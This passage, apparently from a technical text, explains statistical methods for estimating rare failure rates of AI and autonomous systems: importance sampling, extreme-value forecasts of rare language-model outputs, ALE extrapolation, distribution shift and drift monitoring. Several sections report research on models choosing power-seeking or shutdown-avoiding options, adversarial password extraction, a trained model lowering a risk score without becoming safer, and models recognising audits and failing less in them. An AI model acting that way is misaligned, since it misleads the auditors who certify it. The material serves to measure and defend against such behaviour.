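Upper bound = estimate + √[2V × ln(2/β) ÷ *n*] + 7W × ln(2/β) ÷ [3(*n* − 1)]

Here V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. The last term allows for failures with large weights that the test missed by chance, and it makes the bound loose when no failures turn up. With β at 5% and a largest weight of 2, the bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 17/*n*, compared with 3/*n* for direct sampling, so the method improves on direct sampling only if the tester finds failures.

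One of their tests used a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. A statistical model learned from trial runs which starting conditions led to failure, and the researchers drew 15% of a million simulations from that region and the rest from the operating distribution. The upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from direct sampling, and the true rate was about 1.37%. The learned region missed some failures, so the simulations from the operating distribution were essential. The gain is small, and a failure rate above 1% is not rare. In a simpler test, of a car braking behind another, the bound approached the true rate of 0.845% much faster than with direct sampling.

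Such a guarantee applies only to the simulator. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article about the same work by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, states that the guarantee holds only if the simulator represents the real system well enough and the assumed operating distribution is appropriate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without any evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes. It also describes a set of 52 driving scenarios of which only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

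Suppose importance sampling puts a car's simulated failure probability at 1 in a million trips, but the simulator leaves out a hazard that causes one failure in every 100,000 trips. The true rate is then eleven times the estimate. Engineers can compare the simulator with the real machine. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), for example, derives limits on how far a model's predictions can be from a system's average behaviour, which hold with a stated probability. But a simulator can predict a car's motion accurately and still leave out hazards such as black ice.

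An error in the operating distribution is easier to correct. If wet nights make up 2% of driving instead of the assumed 1%, the detector's failure probability nearly doubles, to 0.00041. The tester can calculate this by reweighting the old results, as long as the wet nights in the test resemble those on the road.

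## Extrapolating to failures that no test has shown

A developer who has tried 1,000 queries without a failure can still measure how close each one came to failing. Extrapolation uses the queries that came closest as the basis for forecasting the worst result in a much larger deployment. It can estimate failure rates far below the rule of three's upper bound, but only by assuming that the pattern in the tests continues outside them.

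### What floods have in common with queries

Engineers who build a dam may have to plan for a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, even if the river's records go back only 40 years. Extreme value theory helps them extend the records. Its central theorem is about the highest of many independent measurements. If the distribution of that highest value settles into a stable shape as the measurements accumulate (after shifting and rescaling), the shape must belong to one of three families:

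- In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high level shrinks by about the same factor with every further step up.
- In the Fréchet family, it shrinks more slowly, so a new record can be many times the old one.
- In the Weibull family, there is a ceiling that no measurement can exceed.

The Gumbel case is the easiest to extrapolate. If a river rises above four metres one year in 5 and above five metres one year in 20, each extra metre divides the chance by four. If that pattern continues, the river will rise above six metres one year in 80 and above seven metres one year in 320.

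The engineers cannot tell from the theorem which family their river belongs to, or how high the water must be before the pattern holds. The theorem also does not help with a flood that has a new cause, such as the collapse of another dam upstream.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace the height of the river with a query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. Their method has five steps:

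1. Draw *m* test queries at random and find the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p* and, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share *S* of all queries would score higher than each. The estimate is 1/(*m* + 1) for the highest score, 2/(*m* + 1) for the next, and so on.
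4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, through the ten points. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in *n* exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

At that score, which we can call Q(*n*), the share *S* is 1/*n* and its logarithm is −ln *n*. Therefore

−ln *n* = *a* × Q(*n*) + *b*

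Q(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q(*n*))).

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million, the tenth highest is 1 in 100 million, and the other eight lie on the line between them. The line then has *a* = −8.00 and *b* = −27.92:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
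| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | from the test |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | from the test |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

The probabilities, as powers of ten, have exponents of −8, −6, −4.5, −3.4 and −2.5. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, which is the power law the paper describes. An online copy of the paper mistakenly has ln *n* − *b*, and with the wrong sign on *b* the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99%.

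The line also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. For 100,000 queries, this chance is about 0.3%. That is seven times the elicitation probability forecast for the worst query, because many other queries add a little risk and the sample may include one much worse than forecast. Solving the line for *n* in this example shows that about one query in 1.7 billion would have an elicitation probability of 10% or more.

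After 999 tests without a failure, the rule of three allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 queries. Knowing the 999 elicitation probabilities exactly would not lower that bound, because 0.3% of queries could still be of a kind that always fails and that the tests did not include. Extrapolating the line gives an expected 0.003 failures, and this hundred-thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumption that the line continues.

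### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among another 10,000 to 90,000.

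For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all of the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This log-normal method depends mostly on ordinary queries. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error with 100 test queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Average error with 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
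| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, though 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. The other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, and a developer would not know in advance which forecasts those were. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a success rate of 86%, but that is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

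The probability of one exact sentence is also a narrow measure, because a model can convey the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecast error was only 0.17 powers of ten. The error was probably smaller partly because the task was easier, since a forecast cannot be wrong by many powers of ten when the true probability is close to 1. Three-quarters of the time, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the key term would exceed 50%.

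They also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A developer most needs a forecast when no prompt in the test has made the bad choice the more likely one. In those cases, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, and the gap between the methods narrowed.

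Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line across six powers of ten, and their experiments covered at most about three.

### When the line misleads

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the errors in this forecast come from. With ten points, the line tends to be too steep, which makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the actual figure is about one in 1,780, while the assumed figure for the tenth highest score is accurate to within about 5%. The top point therefore sits too far to one side and tilts the line. This fits the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which were too high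 about two-thirds of the time. Placing the points differently can remove the bias, but not the random error from relying on ten scores.

The true pattern may also be curved. The forecast is again too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare, bad kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a language model instructed never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts that tried to extract it were moderately effective, but 0.32% came from an automated search for strings that make the model fail. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one. A line fitted to such a test is accurate for the moderate prompts but useless for predicting the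 worst one.

Real prompts can cause the same kind of underestimate. The researchers took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, extrapolating only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, gave a forecast about 60 times too low.

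The difference from the earlier results probably lies in the queries. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from one set of instructions, so a small sample was likely to resemble the rest. Queries from chatbot users have no common source. The same caution applies to Angell and colleagues, who used extreme value theory to forecast the worst of their reworded harmful requests. They estimated the risk of 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and forecast the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups and the forecast rarely covered an unfamiliar request.

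Better curve-fitting can't supply information about inputs that are missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. On new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the risk of a leak, but only because they blocked adjustments that would have made the forecast accurate by making the model worse. In a run without that safeguard, the highest leak probability rose from 11% to over 50%.

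Training a model on a risk score can also teach it to lower the score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password after that. When the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies to check, the original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. This is encouraging, but the method needs a deployment-sized set of training prompts that includes rare kinds, so a developer cannot use it against an attack they have never seen.

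### Rare outputs of very small models

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst query will be. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a model produces a particular output when its inputs come from a known distribution, a task they call low-probability estimation.

The researchers used models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. The model always chose its most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often it would choose a given target token. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so direct sampling would usually never produce the target token. To get reference values, they ran the model on 4.3 billion random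 inputs. Even then, a one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times.

Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target and apply importance sampling. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activations and do not need to find such an input. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works like this:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record its final activations, the numbers from which it calculates the next token.
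2. Split each set of activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, including those from different inputs.
4. Count the share of combinations that would make the model choose the target.

Pairing the two parts across *n* inputs gives *n*² combinations, so 65,536 runs produce about 4.3 billion. The estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest token score, and did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

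The importance sampling methods were the most accurate in Wu and Hilton's comparison. But ARC, the research centre where they did the work, is more interested in extrapolation, because searching for an input that causes a failure may be hopeless. Its example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Anybody can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random. Nobody knows whether dangerous behaviour in a real model would be similarly hard to find. The experiments also covered only single tokens, which a developer could block.

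### When underestimates cost more

To rank the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a penalty for each wrong estimate. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *p̂*, their penalty, known as the Itakura–Saito loss, is

*p*/*p̂* − ln(*p*/*p̂*) − 1

The error measure is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often gave. To avoid infinite errors, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities that the method is supposed to estimate, so nobody could fit the formula this way.

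Parulekar and Liu replaced the penalty with a more general one that needs no such adjustment:

Loss = *p*^(α − 2) × ∫ (*t* − *p*) × (*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *p̂*

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes errors of the same proportion count about equally for common and rare outputs. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to be too low than too high. With ε close to zero, the losses are:

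| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. With this setting, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD, an older method, on the two-layer model. At α = 2, which reproduces the Itakura–Saito loss and penalizes underestimates more, QLD did better than splitting.

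Schwarzer and Niekum argue that, for their own forecasts, an overestimate of unpredictable size is not a dependable safety margin, and that a developer can always add a chosen margin to an accurate estimate. Their argument is also relevant to auditors who choose QLD because it tends to overestimate, since QLD's bias grows as outputs become rarer. However, the errors of the alternative, the splitting method, vary more from one token to the next, and some of its estimates are far too low.

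### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

A developer often has another version of the same model in which the failure is more common, such as the version before safety training. Logit-path extrapolation, a method from 2026, blends the two versions' probabilities for each next token. It measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are frequent, then extends the trend to the safe model. Suppose three evenly spaced blends fail 20%, 2% and 0.2% of the time. If the safe model is three more steps along and the trend holds, it fails twice in a million answers.

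Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how to do this from a single blend. For each possible next token *u*, they define

*d*(*u*) = ln(probability in the base model) − ln(probability in the fine-tuned model)

ln *p*_α(*u*) = ln(probability in the base model) + α × *d*(*u*) − ln *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the loss function.) Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values go beyond the base model and exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning suppressed.

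Their main example is a version of the model Qwen3-8B that they trained to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. It typically doesn't fail in 2,000 attempts. Measuring the base and fine-tuned models' failure rates directly took over 350,000 attempts. A line through four exaggerated models, with 1,024 attempts each, came within a factor of about 2.5 of both rates.

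ALE needs only one of those four points, because the failures at that point also reveal the slope. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of *p*_α(*y*) over all failing answers *y*. The derivative of any positive function equals the function times the derivative of its logarithm, so

Slope of P(α) = Σ *p*_α(*y*) × [slope of ln *p*_α(*y*)]

Dividing both sides by P(α) turns the left side into the slope of ln P(α). On the right, each failing answer's weight becomes its share of all failures, so

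Slope of ln P(α) = average slope of ln *p*_α(*y*) among failures

The slope for one answer is its score. Each token in the answer contributes the difference between its own *d* and the average *d* of all the tokens the model could have chosen at that point, and the score is the sum of these differences. Both models' probabilities are already available from generating the answer, so calculating the score takes almost no extra compute.

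At α = 4.5, the exaggerated model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12.1%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away. If the average score were 1.6 (an invented figure), the estimate would be

0.121 × e^(−5.5 × 1.6) = 0.000018, or about 1 in 55,000

The distance makes the result sensitive to the slope. An average score that was wrong by 0.2 would change the estimate threefold.

The tester also has to choose α. If it is too low, failures are scarce, and if it is too high, nearly every answer fails and the trend flattens. ALE first generates answers at many values of α and measures how far each altered model has moved from the base model, which does not require anyone to judge the answers. It then picks a point near the end of the range where the trend appears straight, and gives no estimate if more than half of the answers at that point are failures.

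The researchers compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular model and coding task. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 answers. Each batch had 1,024 labelled answers, and ALE generated roughly three times that many including the unlabelled ones.

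Importance sampling was more accurate on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form, but it used about four times as many labels. On longer programs, its estimates were sometimes far off. In one case, the exaggerated model never wrote any of the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model produced, and the importance sampling estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60, while ALE's estimate was 31% too high.

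That success may be partly luck. Suppose a model makes one kind of mistake in 2 answers per million and another kind in 8, and the exaggerated model makes only the first kind. The sampled scores then contain almost no information about the second kind, so even a perfect extrapolation would give 2 per million instead of 10. ALE's worst estimate was about eight times too low, on a task where the sampled failures covered only 12% of the fine-tuned model's failures. Another estimate was five times too high.

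All 41 targets had at least five failures in the direct count, so the study does not show whether ALE works for rarer failures. It also used only one base model and short pieces of code. With longer answers, the two versions have more opportunities to fail in different ways.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods need different kinds of access, and their errors measure different things:

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Range tested | Typical error |
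|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail line | Elicitation probabilities of test queries | The top scores follow a line, and the test has every important kind of query | Worst of 10,000–90,000 queries, from 100–1,000 | Factor of 50 on average; 72% within a factor of 10 |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Model's internals and the exact input distribution | The search finds inputs that fail | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, single tokens | Often zero for the rarest outputs |
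| QLD | Final activations | Two parts of the activations vary independently | Same | Too high, most of all for the rarest outputs |
| Splitting on activations | Final activations | The fitted distribution of activations is right | Same | Less biased than QLD, but more scattered |
| Logit-path line | Token probabilities of two versions | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a line | One coding task in the ALE study | Within a factor of about 2.5 |
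| ALE | Token probabilities of two versions | The slope at one point holds all the way to the target | 41 coding targets, down to a few in 100,000 | Factor of 1.4; 37 of 41 within a factor of 3 |

An outside tester who can only send queries to a chatbot could use the Gumbel-tail method, but would have to estimate each elicitation probability by repeated sampling. With 500 answers per query, most estimates of probabilities much below 1 in 500 would be zero, leaving few points for fitting the line. A developer with both versions of the model could use ALE to estimate the smaller probabilities and then fit the line to them. The forecast would still depend on whether the test queries included the kinds that cause the worst failures.

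## When test conditions differ from real use

Even if the operating distribution matches the test distribution at first, it drifts away as hospitals buy new scanners, fraudsters change their methods, and people ask chatbots about events that happened after the developer's tests. How much this distribution shift reduces an estimate's accuracy depends on what has changed and how rare the failures are.

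### What each kind of shift does to the error rates

Let *x* be an input, such as a head scan, and *y* the truth about it, such as whether it shows a bleed. Statisticians distinguish three pure cases:

- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but P(*y* given *x*) does not. A given scan is as likely as before to show a bleed.
- In label shift, the base rate changes, but P(*x* given *y*) does not. Scans with bleeds look the same as before, and so do scans without them.
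- In concept shift, P(*y* given *x*) changes. The same scan now has a different chance of counting as positive.

Take an invented bleed detector and a test of 10,000 scans, 9,000 of them sharp and 1,000 blurry. One scan in ten shows a bleed, whether sharp or blurry. On sharp scans, the detector misses 10% of bleeds and has a false positive rate of 2%. On blurry ones, it misses 40% and has a false positive rate of 10%. The table shows the test result and the effect of changing one thing at a time:

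| | Bleeds in 10,000 scans | False negative rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 | 13% | 2.8% | 78% |
| Covariate shift: half the scans are blurry | 1,000 | 25% | 6.0% | 58% |
| Label shift: only 1% of scans show a bleed | 100 | 13% | 2.8% | 24% |
| Concept shift: doctors start to count tiny bleeds | 1,300 | 28% | 2.2% | 83% |

Label shift changes the proportion of positives to negatives but not the makeup of either group. The false negative rate is a share of the positives and the false positive rate is a share of the negatives, so both stay the same. Positive predictive value, however, depends on the proportion of positives to negatives.

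In the last row, doctors reclassify 300 scans that they used to call normal. The detector had flagged 60 of them, so those false alarms become correct flags and the other 240 scans become misses. A hospital that checked only the flagged scans would conclude that the software had improved, although its miss rate had more than doubled.

Real changes usually mix these cases. The earlier calculation for a clinic that scans people without symptoms assumed pure label shift and gave a positive predictive value of 8%. Bleeds in people without symptoms are probably smaller too, so the true figure would be lower.

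### Why rare failure rates are fragile

Suppose a developer has measured a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and 0.1% of real traffic is of a new kind that fails 10% of the time. The true failure probability is

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00011

That is 11 times the measured figure. The same new traffic would raise the failure rate of a system that fails 10% of the time to only 10.1%, even if every query of the new kind failed.

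The developer would have needed 300,000 failure-free test queries to establish the original figure. About 27,000 queries drawn at random from real traffic would have had a 95% chance of including at least one failure, which would have shown that something was wrong. When failures are rare, a modest sample that represents real use can be more informative than a large one that doesn't.

### Two bounds on the damage

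A tester who knows roughly how far the two distributions differ can limit the error. The first bound uses the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each kind of case in the test and in use. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives it in this form:

|operating rate − test rate| ≤ TV × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate)

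The highest and lowest rates are those of the individual kinds of case. The bound holds because turning the test mix into the operating mix means replacing a fraction of the cases equal to TV, and each replacement can at worst swap a case of the kind with the lowest rate for one of the kind with the highest.

In one of deVadoss's examples, one group makes up 1% of cases and fails 15% of the time, while all other cases fail 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2.1%, so an audit of 400 cases with a 5% target correctly passes the system 85% of the time. If the group grew to 30% of cases, the total variation distance between the old and new mix of cases would be 0.29. The overall rate could then rise by at most 0.29 times the 13-point gap between the two failure rates, or 3.8 percentage points. This bound is exact when there are only two kinds of case, so the rate would reach 5.9%, above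 the target.

The bound is nearly useless for rare failures. In the earlier example, TV is 0.001. If nobody knows how often the new kind fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.00101, about 100 times the measured figure. A useful bound would require showing that the two distributions differ by no more than about 1 case in 100,000, which is harder than measuring the failure rate directly.

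The second bound uses the density ratio, the same quantity as the weights in importance sampling. If no kind of case is more than W times as common in use as in the test, then

operating rate ≤ W × test rate

This bound scales with the failure rate, so it is the useful one for rare events. If wet nights are twice as common on the road as in a test of a car's pedestrian detector, and no other condition is more than twice as common, the failure probability can at most double, whether it was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. To allow for this doubling (W = 2), a developer with a target of 1 in 2,000 must show a rate of 1 in 4,000 in the test, which takes about 12,000 failure-free trials instead of 5,990.

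A kind of case that the test never included makes W infinite. The tester can treat such cases separately. If they make up a share ε of real use, the worst assumption is that they all fail:

operating rate ≤ W × test rate + ε

With ε at 0.1%, this again gives about 100 times the measured rate. The density ratio accounts for known cases that become more common, but you can only find out how much real traffic is new by examining it.

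### Reweighting to the operating distribution

A tester who knows the mix of inputs in real use can correct the estimate instead of bounding it. In its test, the bleed detector made an error of either type on 2.8% of the sharp scans and 13% of the blurry ones. If half the scans in use are blurry, the reweighted error rate is 0.5 × 2.8% + 0.5 × 13%, or 7.9%, compared with 3.8% in the test. The corrected estimate is less precise because the 1,000 blurry scans in the test now have half the weight. Its standard error is 0.5 percentage points, up from 0.2.

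Listing the kinds of case is easy for blurry scans but hard for a railway. Wiesbrock proposes doing it systematically with a probabilistic model of the operational design domain. Engineers first write an ontology, a structured list of what a driverless train can encounter, such as curves, signals, weather and people. They then state how common each feature is and add simple rules for features that depend on one another, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. Testers can draw new cases from the model or use its probabilities to reweight old ones.

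Reweighting old results requires at least some tests of every combination that matters, and the cases within each class should all be about equally likely to fail. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly meet the second condition systematically, but thinks any approximation of the real distribution is better than none. This is reasonable for average accuracy, but when failures are rare, an error in one small probability can dominate the result. If nearly all failures occur when somebody is on the track in fog, and the approximation makes that situation ten times too rare, the estimated failure rate will be nearly ten times too low.

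The choice of distribution also matters commercially, because it can determine whether a system passes an audit. In deVadoss's simulation of 500 invented deployments, each developer declared the mix of cases that an auditor would use to test the system. The true failure rate was above the 5% target in 421 of the systems. These systems passed 0.2% of the time if their developers declared the mix honestly and 46% of the time if they declared the most favourable mix. A large enough penalty for declarations that did not match later traffic brought the pass rate back to 0.2%, but such a penalty works only if somebody independent can see the traffic.

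### Estimating errors without labels

After deployment, a company has plenty of new cases but often does not know the right answers. If only the base rate has changed, it can estimate the new one from the share of cases flagged, using the Rogan-Gladen formula. When the bleed detector moves to the place where few patients have bleeds, it flags 3.64% of scans:

Base rate = (3.64% − 2.8%) ÷ (0.87 − 0.028) = 1%

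This is correct, as is the resulting positive predictive value of 24%. But suppose the company applies the same formula when half the scans are blurry. The detector then flags 12.9% of them, so the formula gives a base rate of 12% and a positive predictive value of 81%. Both are higher than the true values, 10% and 58%, because the formula counts the extra false alarms as bleeds.

Confidence-based methods make a different assumption. Average thresholded confidence, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in two steps:

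1. On labelled test cases, find the confidence level that has as many cases below it as the system made errors. If the system was wrong on 5% of cases, this is the level that 5% of cases fall below.
2. On unlabelled new cases, count the share below that level. If it is 12%, the estimated error rate is 12%.

Garg and colleagues found this method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on the image and text datasets they tried. It fails when the system is confidently wrong on the new cases. In 2024, Jakub Białek and colleagues tested a related method that first recalibrates the confidence scores for the new mix of inputs. It beat the alternatives across more than 900 combinations of model and US census data, but it assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

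Agreement-based methods estimate accuracy on new data by comparing the predictions of several models. Christina Baek and colleagues observed in 2022 that when many models' accuracies on old and new data fall on a straight line (after a rescaling), the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to fall on the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. If the agreement rates do not form a line, the estimate may be unreliable. In 2024, Rahul Saxena and colleagues extended the method to large pretrained models. To get copies of one model that disagreed often enough, they had to start each copy's final layer from different random values, because shuffling the training data or using different parts of it did not work reliably.

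Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement between models have trouble when the models make the same mistakes, as language models often do. If a change in conditions adds shared mistakes, agreement stays high while accuracy falls.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid assumptions. The concept shift in the table shows why. The 10,000 scans and the detector's scores, confidence and flags are the same before and after the doctors change their definition, but the detector's error rate rises from 3.8% to 5.6%. Any method that uses only the scans must give the same estimate both times, so at least one estimate is wrong. Labelling even a few hundred recent cases tests the assumption directly, at least for errors that are not rare.

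### The Epic sepsis model

A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-known case of a medical model that did worse in use than its maker's figures suggested. Epic, an American supplier of health records software, had installed it at hundreds of hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test using records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

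At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%). It caught 33% of all stays with sepsis (its sensitivity). It flagged about 22 new patients a day, 19 of them wrongly. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. A lower base rate cannot explain the drop, because label shift does not affect how positives rank against negatives. Either the patients and records differed in other ways, or the two evaluations measured different things.

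A later study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests that the second explanation matters a good deal. It examined about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before the first blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect infection. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, and a warning that comes after a doctor has ordered the test is of little use even if it is accurate.

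Results from emergency departments also vary. At two county hospitals in Texas, Daniel Ostermayer and colleagues (2024) found that the model had a sensitivity of 15% and a positive predictive value of 8%. A weak detector can still help if staff have time to act on its alerts. In a randomised trial in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and withheld them for others. Patients whose alerts the staff could see received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients.

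Epic released a second version in 2022 that relies less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 results therefore can't be taken as the current product's error rates. Local training should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it makes each hospital's version slightly different, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the system works at another.

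### Drift monitors and their own false alarms

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the first version's daily alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The alert count alone was not enough to tell whether the false positive rate had risen or the remaining patients were sicker. The Michigan hospital turned off its alerts in April 2020.

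Companies use drift monitors to detect such changes automatically. A monitor that compares recent inputs with the test data needs no labels, but it can raise many false alarms. If it checks 50 features a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 92% of days when nothing has changed. Lowering the chance to 0.1% per feature cuts this to about one day in 20, but makes the monitor more likely to miss small changes.

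With enough data, a monitor also detects changes that are real but unimportant. At a million scans a day, a rise in blurry scans from 10.0% to 10.2% is far larger than chance would produce, yet it would increase the bleed detector's error rate by only 0.02 percentage points. But concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, and then no input monitor can detect it.

Monitoring failures directly avoids both problems but requires a judge and takes time. deVadoss simulated a monitor based on the betting approach to testing, with a 5% limit on false alarms. In each run of 2,000 cases, the failure rate started at 2% and rose halfway through. When it rose to 20%, the monitor detected the change in every run, after an average of 55 cases. When it rose to 8%, the monitor detected the change in only 45% of runs, after an average of 490 cases. Real monitors would be slower, because the simulation assumed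 immediate and correct labels. They would also raise more false alarms if failures came in clusters, as Pony AI's disengagements did.

Switching to people after an alarm also has a cost. In the simulation, people failed on 1% of cases. When the system's failure rate had risen to 8%, switching to people prevented 7 failures per 100 cases, so it was worthwhile only if having a person handle a case cost less than 7% as much as a failure. At twice that cost, the monitored arrangement had fewer failures but a higher total cost, so a regulator who counted only failures would mistake the switch for an improvement.

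### Models that can recognise a test

A language model can create a shift by responding differently in tests than in real use. This is a form of covariate shift, since the model reacts to cues that are common in tests and rare in use, such as a contrived story or an odd file name. Reweighting the test results cannot correct the shift if every test contains such a cue.

deVadoss calculates how badly this can mislead an auditor. Let *p* be the true failure probability, *d* the chance that the system recognises a trial as a test, and *s* the proportion by which recognition reduces its failures. The failure probability during the test is then *p* × (1 − *ds*). The audit has 400 trials and a target of 5%. Allowing up to 11 failures keeps the risk of false certification below 2.5% if the system behaves normally. With *s* = 0.6, the chance of false certification is:

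| Share of trials recognised | True rate 6% | True rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| Half | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| Three-quarters | 33% | 6.1% |
| All | 74% | 37% |

In the bottom row, a system that fails 6% of the time in real use fails only 2.4% of the time in the audit, so it usually passes. Running more trials makes false certification more likely, because it gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the audit, not in real use. With 1,600 trials and the same 2.5% limit, the chance of false certification is over 99.9%.

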